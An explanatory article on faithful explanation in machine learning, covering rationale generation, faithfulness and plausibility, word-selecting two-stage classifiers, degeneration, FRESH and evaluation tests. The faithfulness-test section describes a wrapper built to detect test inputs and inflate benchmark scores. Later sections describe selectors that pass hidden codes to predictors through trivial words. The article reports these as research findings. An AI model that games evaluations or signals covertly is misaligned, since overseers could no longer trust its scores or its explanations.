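# Explanations Built into the Decision: How Faithful They Are and What They Cost

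## What it means to build an explanation into a decision

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what a machine-learning system does. These systems are mostly neural networks, which turn an input into a decision through millions or billions of small numerical operations. A person can print out these operations but can't read them as a reason for the decision. A network trained directly from input to decision, with no explanation built in, is called a black-box model.

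There are two broad ways to get an explanation: the model decides and a further step writes an account of the decision, or the model computes the explanation first and makes the decision from it. Explanation-first designs differ in what they pass on to the decision, which may be a few words, a list of scores, a stretch of reasoning or a program. The plainest form of the opposite order is rationale generation, in which a model is trained or prompted to write a human-sounding justification that the decision need not depend on.

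### Rationale generation

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built an early system of this sort for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river on floating logs. They treated explanation as a translation problem. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave 225 moves, each paired with a spoken reason. From this commentary the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game, and trained a neural translation network on those sentences. The network takes in the board before the move, the move itself and the board after it, and produces a sentence like one a player might say.

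The explanation generator receives none of the calculation the game-playing agent used to pick its move. One of its inputs is the board after the move, which did not exist when the agent chose. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that their text need not reflect the real decision process. They argued that people also make up plausible reasons on the spot, and that others still learn something from those reasons.

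The system worked by its own standards. On three test maps, its sentences matched the right grammar rule 69 to 80% of the time, compared with 17 to 20% for always using the most common rule. This score measures how well a sentence fits the situation on the board. The researchers then showed 53 adults videos of three robots that moved identically. One robot gave the generated sentences, one only announced its moves, and one printed utility values, the kind of number a reinforcement-learning agent compares when it picks an action. The adults most often ranked the robot with generated sentences first and the one with utility values last, even though the utility values were probably closest to the cause of the moves.

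The follow-up *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) widens the gap. It dropped the grammar and trained the translator directly on more than 2,000 explanations spoken by 60 players. One version of the translator received only a seven-by-seven window around the frog, about as much as an agent needs to play well, and the other received the whole board. Asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board version, often because the agent seemed to plan ahead, and 15 chose the narrow one. Yet human players, not the agent, had made the moves in the videos. One participant wanted whole-board explanations from a robot that had erred, to "fix a problem within that reasoning", although the agent in the study had done no such reasoning.

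The translator is working as designed. It learns which sentences people attach to which situations, and readers also judge the sentence against the situation, so the sentence can fit the situation perfectly even when something else caused the move. If someone replaced the agent with another that made the same moves for entirely different reasons, or at random, the translator would receive the same boards and moves and write the same text.

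### Faithfulness and plausibility

The field's usual terms for this come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), where NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents what produced the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg note that when a separate component learns to write explanations from human examples, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

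An explanation can be faithful without being at all plausible, and vice versa. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, gives an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince no one. An explanation taken from people's accounts of how they would decide would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. High plausibility with low faithfulness is the combination to worry about. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible explanation beside it, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

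Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because they don't know what produced the decision. Improved performance by the system's users is also weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and they would do better at their task even though every highlight misdescribes how the model made its decision.

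They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". In practice, it matters how faithful an explanation is, on which task and for which inputs.

### Deciding from the explanation

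The explanation-first designs try to gain faithfulness through structure. They have two stages. An explainer reads the input and produces the explanation, and a predictor makes the decision from the explanation alone:

input → explainer → explanation → predictor → decision

The explanation is thus a bottleneck through which all information used for the decision is meant to pass. In rationale generation, the explanation is outside the path from input to decision, so removing it would not change any decision.

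A system has to decide whether this product review is positive or negative: "Sturdy, and it holds my heaviest textbooks. A bit expensive for plastic, and the clamps come off."

When the explanation consists of selected words, the explainer is a selector that picks a subset of the words in the input. Suppose it keeps "sturdy", "holds my heaviest textbooks" and "expensive". These words are the highlight, also called an "extractive rationale" in much of the literature, and the predictor classifies the review from them. In symbols, the selector *s* turns the text *x* into a string of ones and zeros, one digit per word, and the predictor *p* receives only the words marked with a one. The decision is *p*(*s*(*x*) ⊙ *x*), where ⊙ means "keep the marked words and blank out the rest".

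With concept scores, the explainer rates the review on properties that people have names for. It might give 0.9 for sturdiness, 0.3 for value for money and 0.4 for well-made parts. The predictor receives only these scores, not the review. A very simple predictor could count sturdiness three times and the other two concepts once each, for a total of 3.4 out of 5, and answer "positive" for any total above 2.5.

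For a written explanation, the explainer writes a new sentence: "The buyer finds that it does its job and treats the price and the clamps as small faults." The predictor reads that sentence without the review and outputs "positive".

### The exclusion guarantee and its limits

The structure guarantees that the predictor never received the parts of the input left out of the explanation. Rationale generation offers nothing comparable to this exclusion guarantee. If the selector drops the words about the clamps, a reader can tell without inspecting any weights that the predictor did not use them.

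The guarantee holds only if the explanation is the predictor's sole input. Some systems generate an explanation and give the predictor both the explanation and the original text. Lyu and colleagues point out that such a predictor can ignore the explanation entirely.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the predictor, not how the explainer, which reads the whole review, chooses the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) compares two imaginary models that classify a long, mixed Amazon review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the text to serve as a summary. A predictor given only "nice" can hardly answer anything but "positive", so the explainer must have already weighed price against strength, and the highlight doesn't show how. A customer couldn't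 tell from that highlight whether sturdiness counted for anything.

In their more troubling case, a film reviewer mentions Iran and is disappointed by the film's length. Suppose the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human examples that people do not give such reasons. It decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the decision. The exclusion guarantee still holds, because the predictor never received the word "Iran".

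It also remains open whether the predictor uses the explanation as a person would. Someone who sees "sturdy" highlighted assumes that the word's meaning produced the prediction. The predictor may instead respond to a hidden message, such as how many words the selector kept. Similarly, a concept score may suffer from leakage, meaning that it carries information beyond what the concept's name stands for. Programs have the same weakness when their parts are learned. To determine whether a picture contains more donuts than bagels, a neural module network runs something like *compare(count(donuts), count(bagels))*, with a small neural network carrying out each named step. But training usually checks only the final answer, so the "compare" module could produce it alone while the counts go unused. Lyu and colleagues report that experiments have confirmed failures of this kind.

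Many researchers nonetheless describe two-stage designs as "faithful by construction". That description is accurate for the exclusion guarantee but too strong for the whole path from review to verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any model's inherent interpretability as a claim to verify, with the same tests used for explanations written after the decision.

### Four kinds of test

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Both measures compare the model's confidence in its original decision before and after a cut to the text:

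sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlight alone

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the highlight

Suppose a black-box model is 90% confident that the book-holder review is positive. Given only the highlighted words it is 85% confident, and given only the remaining words 40%. Sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.50. Low is good for sufficiency, because the highlight alone nearly reproduces the decision, and high is good for comprehensiveness, because little support remains once the highlight has gone. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that high is good for both.)

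Removing words from a review makes it unlike the model's training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far one can exploit this. They wrapped an ordinary model in a detector that identifies whether the input is the full text, only the highlight, or the text without the highlight. In the last two cases, it sets the confidence to whatever gives the best score. On movie reviews, comprehensiveness for one highlighting method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the model's accuracy and highlights stayed the same. Highlights picked at random scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence by itself.

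Sufficiency and comprehensiveness mean something different for a two-stage design. The predictor always works from the highlight, so the sufficiency gap is zero by definition. DeYoung and colleagues did not compute either score for such models because they regarded them as inherently faithful. Comprehensiveness can understate how much the predictor relied on the highlight. If a review calls the product both "strong" and "sturdy" and the selector gives the predictor only one of those words, deleting that word and running the system again may not change the prediction.

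A more useful form of the sufficiency question is whether the explanation is enough for a *correct* decision, and the bottleneck can make correct decisions less likely. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested written explanations on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. On the harder version of the dataset, a predictor given the human explanation and the answer choices, but not the question, was right 68.6% of the time. Adding the question raised accuracy to 80.8%. When a model wrote the explanations, accuracy without the question fell to 45.5%. Showing the predictor the question would recover accuracy but give up the exclusion guarantee.

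Intervention means changing part of an explanation by hand and observing how the decision changes. It suits two-stage designs particularly well, since their explanation lies on the path to the decision. In the example above, lowering the book holder's sturdiness score from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the total from 3.4 to 1.3 and turns the verdict negative. Editing a sentence from the Frogger translator, by contrast, does not change how the frog moves. An intervention that changes the decision shows that the predictor uses the score and in which direction, but not whether the score measures sturdiness alone. An intervention that leaves the decision unchanged is ambiguous when reasons overlap. Lyu and colleagues observe that when a review calls a film mediocre and maybe even bad, removing only "mediocre" or only "bad" may not change the verdict, because the other word is enough.

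The last kind of test measures whether a person can predict the model's behaviour with the explanation's help, a property known as simulatability. In forward simulation, people predict the model's decision on a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's decision on one input and predict what it will do when that input is altered. For the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again. For the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's response to altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original decisions. Both tests measure the explanations' contribution by how much participants' predictions improved between rounds.

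Simulatability is the test closest to what a user wants, and it bears directly on whether people and the predictor read an explanation the same way. It also mixes the two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate, since people may fail the test when an explanation is unfaithful or when they do not understand it. In forward simulation, an explanation can also make the decision easy to predict by giving it away, regardless of what led to the decision.

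Researchers now often use a second model to make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used this method and found that, for every model evaluated, the model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour on related inputs. These explanations also contained information that an outside observer's explanations lacked. This is evidence against dismissing all such explanations as decoration. If explanations without an exclusion guarantee can already help an observer predict a model, a two-stage design that gives up accuracy for the guarantee has to offer something more, such as a decision that people can correct by editing the explanation.

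## Selecting words and classifying from them: the 2016 beer-review model

The word-selecting design goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They wanted highlights that are short, hold together as phrases, and are enough to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The model trains only on reviews and their ratings, with no words marked as important, so it has to learn which words matter from the ratings.

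### One cost for two networks

The selector reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. It then randomly draws a 1 or a 0 for each word using that probability, and the resulting string is the mask. The draws are independent in the simpler version, while in the recurrent version each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to complete a phrase or avoid repeating a word. The predictor receives only the words marked with a 1 and outputs a rating between 0 and 1.

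Both networks train on the same cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches in the mask)

Without the λ₁ term, the selector could pass on the whole review, and the system would be an ordinary black-box model. The λ₂ term penalises scattered selections by counting every place where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back. Three words selected from the middle of a review cause two switches if they form one phrase and six if they are isolated. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, values within the range that Lei and colleagues used, the total penalty is 0.0021 for the phrase and 0.0045 for the isolated words. The difference is large enough to matter because the squared error of their best full-text predictor was only about 0.009.

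Nothing in this cost refers to what the words mean. That omission causes most of the trouble described below.

### Training through a coin toss

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor, whose output changes smoothly with its weights, but not for the selector. If the selector's probability for the word "ruby" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the draw almost always comes out the same and the loss doesn't change. Occasionally the draw flips and the loss jumps, but neither outcome gives the program a slope it can use.

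The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. But a review of 145 words, about the average length in the beer data, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, which is more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the slope from a few sampled masks, in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. If *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing mask *z*, then:

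average cost = Σ cost(*z*) × *p*(*z*)

slope of the average cost = Σ cost(*z*) × slope of *p*(*z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) × cost(*z*) × slope of log *p*(*z*)

The last step uses the fact that the slope of log *p* is the slope of *p* divided by *p*. The result is again an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few draws can approximate it. Each draw contributes the mask's loss multiplied by the slope of its log-probability. The loss is a number and the log-probability is smooth, so the program never has to differentiate through the random sampling. In effect, each training step makes the sampled masks less probable in proportion to their loss, so low-loss masks become more probable relative to high-loss ones.

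The drawback is noise, because a mask over 145 words gets a single score, which doesn't show which words helped. Early in training, both versions of the selector picked poor highlights, and precision rose only after several passes through the data.

### The beer reviews

The main experiment used about 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Reviewers there rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately, and also give an overall score. For 994 of the reviews, human annotators had recorded which aspect each sentence discusses. These annotations make it possible to check whether a model trained to predict only the appearance rating takes its highlights from the sentences about appearance.

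A beer rated well for one aspect tends to be rated well for the others. The average correlation between two aspects is 63.5%, so a model could predict appearance quite well from remarks about taste. To weaken this shortcut, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other four with a simple regression and kept the reviews where that prediction was furthest off. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste, which remained more than 50% correlated with the overall score.

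The table gives precision, the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. All methods selected about 13 or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model using single words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Network with attention weights, highest-weighted words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
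| Lei and colleagues, independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, recurrent draws | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These results are strong for a model trained without marked sentences, and its rating error stayed close to that of the full-text predictor even when it selected few words. But the measure mostly tests whether the model finds the right topic. Any word in a sentence about appearance counts as correct, including "a" and the full stop, so a selector that finds the right sentence scores well whichever words it takes.

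Lei and colleagues also tried the design on AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, where the task is to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Highlights covering about 12% of the text scored 54.6 on a standard ranking measure, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. Forum questions contain a lot of irrelevant detail, and dropping most of it seems to have helped slightly.

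### Masks that let gradients through

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the coin toss with a draw that ordinary gradients can pass through. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which set the shape of a probability distribution between 0 and 1. The program picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and converts it:

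*k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*)

It then stretches the range of *k* to run from, say, −0.1 to 1.1, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, *u* = 0.9 gives 1, and *u* = 0.5 gives 0.575. Over many draws, about 16% of the mask values are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1.

All the randomness now comes from *u*, which doesn't depend on the selector. The rest is arithmetic on *a* and *b*, so for words with in-between values, the training program can compute whether a little more or less of that word would have lowered the loss. The chance that a word gets a value above zero also has an exact formula, so Bastings and colleagues could set a target, such as 13% of the words, and have training adjust the length penalty until the selector met it. When they tried the same thing with the coin-toss model, training became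 unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

At the same selection rates, precision on the beer reviews was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for the researchers' own rebuild of the 2016 model. On film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, the new masks gave 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the coin-toss model and 47.4% for the full text. Better training thus recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck on this task.

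The repair makes the explanation slightly less precise, though. Even after training, a word may reach the predictor at partial strength, with a mask value such as 0.6. The exclusion guarantee covers only words with a value of exactly zero, and a plain highlight doesn't show fractional values.

Other researchers fixed the training in different ways. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, had already used a related method called the Gumbel trick to make training faster and more stable. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses a version that rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it, but computes the gradients as if no rounding had happened. The predictor therefore receives only whole words, but the gradients are approximate. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoided sampling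 by classifying from each sentence separately and training the model to be most confident on the most useful one. This matched a black-box model at checking factual claims (90.1% against 90.2%) but reached only 60.6% against 90.1% on film reviews, which often contain evidence for both verdicts.

Smoother gradients do not solve what Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs the predictor's errors to find useful words, and the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes on. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, explain that the pair can get stuck if the predictor adapts too quickly to the nearly random highlights at the start of training, because the selector then gets little training signal to change them. Dai and Goebel help small models past this stage by training them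 to imitate the highlights and predictions of a larger, already trained pair.

### Degeneration: trivial words as a code

Consider two short product reviews, the first positive and the second negative:

"The stand is solid and the clips hold."

"The stand is flimsy and the clips snap."

A person would highlight "solid" in the positive review and "flimsy" in the negative one. But the selector receives the whole review and can predict the verdict from it. It could then select "and" in every positive review and "is" in every negative one, and the predictor would only have to learn which word goes with which verdict. Each of these highlights is one word long, causes two switches and leads to the right answer, so it has exactly the same training loss as "solid" or "flimsy". The code may even be easier to learn, since a predictor that uses real evidence also has to learn "sturdy", "wobbly" and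 hundreds of other words. The exclusion guarantee still holds, but the highlight is useless as an explanation.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They argued that it is less likely when the model predicts a fine-grained rating, as in the 2016 experiment, than when it chooses between two classes, because ratings give the selector more detailed feedback. With two classes, the selector needs only two signals to encode the answer. When they rebuilt the 2016 model and had it select 10% of the words, its precision for appearance was 90.1% with ratings and 86.1% with positive or negative labels.

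Yu and colleagues also tested for degeneration directly by training the 2016 model on passages about appearance, with a tight limit on how much text it could select. The model tended to select colour words. In a review that praised a beer for "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected "dark-brown/black color". The researchers took this as a sign that the two networks had divided colours into positive and negative ones. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model given the full text. The evidence is only suggestive, since drinkers may really prefer some colours, but such a preference would not explain why the model left out the explicit praise.

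More capable networks do not fix the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a small recurrent network with BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, inside the 2016 design. It scored the highlights with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the human-marked words the selector found. F1 for smell fell from 41.8 with the small network to 32.0 with BERT. In 12.4% of the test reviews, the BERT version predicted correctly from a highlight that covered at most a fifth of the human-marked words and was at least half punctuation and function words, such as articles and prepositions.

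### A third network for the leftover words

The remedy of Yu and colleagues is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector's cost gains a further term:

max(0, predictor's error − complement predictor's error + *h*)

This term is zero only when the complement predictor's error exceeds the predictor's by at least the margin *h*. In the example above, if the selector passes "and" to the predictor, "solid" stays among the leftover words, where the complement predictor can use it, and the selector's loss increases.

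To test the remedy under difficult conditions, they also built a selector that receives the verdict of a classifier that has read the full text. This selector could use its choice of words as a code for the verdict. The table shows results for appearance with 10% of the words selected.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, no selection | 87.6 | – |
| 2016 design | 82.1 | 86.1 |
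| 2016 design with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Selector receives the verdict | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Selector receives the verdict, with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Giving the selector the verdict raised accuracy almost to the full-text level, but precision fell sharply, as one would expect if the highlighted words were signalling the verdict to the predictor. Adding the complement predictor restored nearly all the precision and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also helped on AskUbuntu, where it scored 48.6 against 43.6 for the 2016 design. The full text scored 51.6, so Yu and colleagues, who used a different training set-up, could not reproduce the benefit of selection.

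However, the leftover words still contained information about the verdict. On the passages about appearance alone, a network could predict the verdict from them 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.6% under the 2016 design. Two people who tried the same task guessed correctly for 63.5% of the texts left by the 2016 design and 58.0% of those left by the verdict-fed selector with its complement predictor. Chance was about 50%.

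The third network, the complement predictor, pushes informative words into the highlight but doesn't ensure that the predictor uses them. In the example, the selector could pass on "solid and" for the positive review and "is flimsy" for the negative one. The leftover words would then contain little evidence, but the predictor could still classify the reviews by "and" and "is". Brinner and Zarrieß likewise regard the complement predictor as only a partial solution to the problem of selectors that determine the verdict.

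### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, showed that degeneration can occur without flaws in the data, such as a word that happens to appear more often in positive reviews. Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain full stops, so a full stop carries no information about the verdict. If the selector, more or less by accident, passes on just a full stop for 300 of the positive reviews and 100 of the negative ones, 75% of those highlights belong to positive reviews. The predictor learns to associate a full stop with a positive verdict, which lowers the training loss for selecting full stops in positive reviews, and the next round of training strengthens the pattern. In a real case from the paper, the standard model correctly classified a beer's appearance as positive from a highlight consisting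 of one full stop.

In a further experiment, they trained a selector on the length and scatter penalties alone, so that it picked about 10% of each review without regard to the verdict. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, and they concluded that the fragments contained very little real sentiment. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments, which may explain its low accuracy. The other predictor did much worse on new reviews, so part of its 95% was probably memorisation. The experiment does show that a predictor can fit its training labels from almost meaningless highlights, and can therefore give the selector misleading feedback.

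Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong verdict. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and flip the verdict. This is much harder if the predictor relies on real praise, because a negative review contains little of it. Training alternates between improving the attacker and teaching the predictor to answer 50–50 on whatever the attacker selects.

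An obvious worry is that many negative reviews contain some real praise. The attacker will find it, and the predictor will learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues answer with a short calculation. Let *P*₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain the praise and *P*₂ the share of negative ones. If the selector always picks it in the former and the attacker always picks it in the latter, the predictor's confidence that praise means "positive" settles at:

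1 − *P*₂ / (2*P*₁ + 2*P*₂)

If praise appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, this gives 90%. Even if praise were equally common in both, it would give 75%, so the verdict would be the same but with lower confidence.

When the selector chose about 10% of the words, adding the attacker raised F1 against the human-marked words from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for smell and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. Accuracy also rose by about two to three points. On hotel reviews, the largest F1 gain was for service, from 33.5 to 47.1. F1 also improved when Liu and colleagues added the attacker to a stronger model in which the selector and predictor share part of their network. They ran each text experiment with only one random seed, but the improvement appeared in every setting they tried.

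The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model, which is the most direct evidence that the model's predictor had come to rely on trivial words. With the remedy, the success rate fell to around 50%, the level of random guessing. Some of that drop is expected because the predictor trains on exactly these attacks, so the better highlights are more independent evidence of progress.

Liu and colleagues compared their highlights with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, which they fine-tuned on the same reviews. Llama scored 60.2 for appearance, 59.8 for smell and 50.4 for palate, so the specialised model did better on two of the three aspects. Llama also produced its verdict before the supporting words, so the highlight played no part in its decision.

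Brinner and Zarrieß train a single network to classify from the full text and to mark the words that support its decision. They never train it to classify from the marked words, so those words do not determine the decision and no code can develop. The classifier should also lose no accuracy. But because it reads the whole review, there is no longer a guarantee that the unmarked words did not affect the decision.

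## Training the selector and the predictor separately: FRESH

Much of the trouble with the 2016 design comes from training two networks on each other's output. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) kept the two stages but trained them separately. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency Thresholding), doesn't need to pass gradients from the predictor back to the selector, so it needs neither REINFORCE nor fractional masks.

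### Score, cut, retrain

FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier, the support model, on full texts and their labels. It uses this model only to score the importance of every word. A fixed rule then cuts each text down to a highlight of preset length, keeping either the highest-scoring words wherever they occur or the unbroken passage with the highest total score. Finally, FRESH trains a new predictor on the highlights alone, which also receives only highlights when it is used.

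The book-holder review ("Sturdy, and it holds my heaviest textbooks. A bit expensive for plastic, and the clamps come off.") has 17 words, so a 20% highlight contains three words. Suppose the scores are 0.22 for "sturdy", 0.20 for "expensive", 0.12 for "heaviest", 0.10 for "holds", 0.06 for "plastic" and 0.01 for small words such as "for". The scattered highlight is then "sturdy … heaviest … expensive". The best unbroken passage is "expensive for plastic", which has a total score of 0.27. A predictor that receives only this passage will probably answer "negative".

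Jain and colleagues used BERT for both models and took the scores from either gradients or attention weights. Gradients measure how much the support model's output would change if a word's representation changed slightly. Attention weights set how much each position in the text contributes when the network updates another position. BERT classifies from a marker at the start of the text, so the researchers used the second-to-last layer's attention weights from that marker to each word.

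Attention weights are a doubtful explanation of the support model. By the second-to-last layer, the position of "sturdy" already contains information from the rest of the review, so a high weight there may be due to what the review says about the clamps. FRESH's exclusion guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, because it concerns the new predictor, which receives the word "sturdy" and none of the support model's internal numbers.

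Accuracy falls when the highlights are chosen using bad importance scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained FRESH on IMDB film reviews, keeping only 2% of the words. Highlights from scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, gave a score of 87.9 out of 100. Highlights from gradients multiplied by the input gave 59.8, while the full text gave 91.1.

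Yet a method's measured faithfulness is a poor guide to how well a predictor trained on its highlights will perform. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, also tried DeepLift, which scores words by comparing the network's activity with its activity on an empty input. On news articles, DeepLift did worse than random scores on sufficiency, but a predictor trained on its highlights did about as well as one trained on highlights from scaled attention. One reason may be that the sufficiency test gives fragments to a model trained on full texts, whereas the FRESH predictor is trained on fragments.

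Separate training also removes the incentive behind degeneration, because it doesn't reward the selector for signalling to the predictor. Signals are still possible, since the choice of words may depend on the support model's own prediction.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't explain why it selected particular words or how the predictor used them. A user also can't shorten or extend the highlight once it has been extracted. The preset length is crude, because the highlight includes unneeded words when a review has only one decisive phrase and leaves out some decisive phrases when a review has ten.

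### Accuracy on five datasets

Two of the five tasks were to classify film-review sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (Movies) as positive or negative. The third was to sort news items into four topics (AGNews). The fourth was to determine whether a medical trial reported that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome (Evidence Inference), and the fifth was to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true (MultiRC). In the last two tasks, the predictor always receives the question as well, so the exclusion guarantee covers only the passage.

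The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. It shows the best of four variants for FRESH (two kinds of score, two ways of cutting) and the better of two variants for the joint models.

| Dataset | Average words | Highlight | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 | .60 |
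| AGNews | 30 | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 | .77 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 | .50 |
| Movies | 728 | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 | – |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 | .44 |

FRESH's scores also varied much less between runs. Over five random seeds on SST, its best variants stayed between .80 and .82, while the 2016 model that selects scattered words ranged from .47 to .84, even after a 20-run search for good penalty settings. But two of the gaps between FRESH and the full text are uncertain. The Movies test set has only 199 reviews, so the difference of .01 is about two reviews. On Evidence Inference, the best FRESH variant ranged from .59 to .73.

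The comparison puts the joint models at somewhat of a disadvantage. These models tended to select the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues forced their highlights to the preset length at test time. They also retrained only BERT's top two layers, and they note that blanking out words, as Bastings and colleagues' method does, may work badly in that setting.

These figures are from 2020, and joint training has since caught up on sentiment. Dai and Goebel's BERT-based joint model, trained in 2026, reached 91.2% accuracy on IMDB with 10% of the words, against 91.4% with the full text. Their results on images suggest that the loss in accuracy grows with the number of classes and shrinks as the network becomes more capable. With 15% of each picture, their largest model fell from 98.4% to 96.4% on a ten-class task and from 94.7% to 83.0% on a 20-class task. Their smallest fell from 96.8%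 to 79.7% on the ten-class task.

Part of the variation in the FRESH results comes from how much text is left. A fifth of an average SST sentence is three words, and one of them may have to be "not". Thirty percent of a film review is more than 200 words, and the full review probably repeats its verdict several times. In AGNews, only six words are left, but a word like "striker" or "shares" is often enough to identify the topic.

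The small loss on MultiRC is less encouraging, because the full-text model scored only .68 on a true-or-false task and its score had little room to fall. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) gave GPT-4 only the evidence that people had marked. On 300 MultiRC examples, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 82.7%. MultiRC questions depend on several sentences at once, and a stronger model seems to get more from the text between them. On Evidence Inference, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 92.0%, presumably because the relevant result is one sentence in a long medical text. Human annotators selected that evidence, so the gain shows what a very good selector could offer, and a learned one may fall well short.

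### What people can do with the fragments

Jain and colleagues also had people do the predictor's task. They took 100 examples each from Movies and MultiRC and showed each highlight to three crowd workers, who guessed the label from the highlight alone, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the highlight's readability from 1 to 5. Each table cell gives accuracy, confidence and readability, in that order.

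| Highlight | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99%, 3.44, 3.82 | 87%, 3.50, 4.16 |
| FRESH, unbroken passage | 92%, 3.31, 3.88 | 69%, 2.78, 3.68 |
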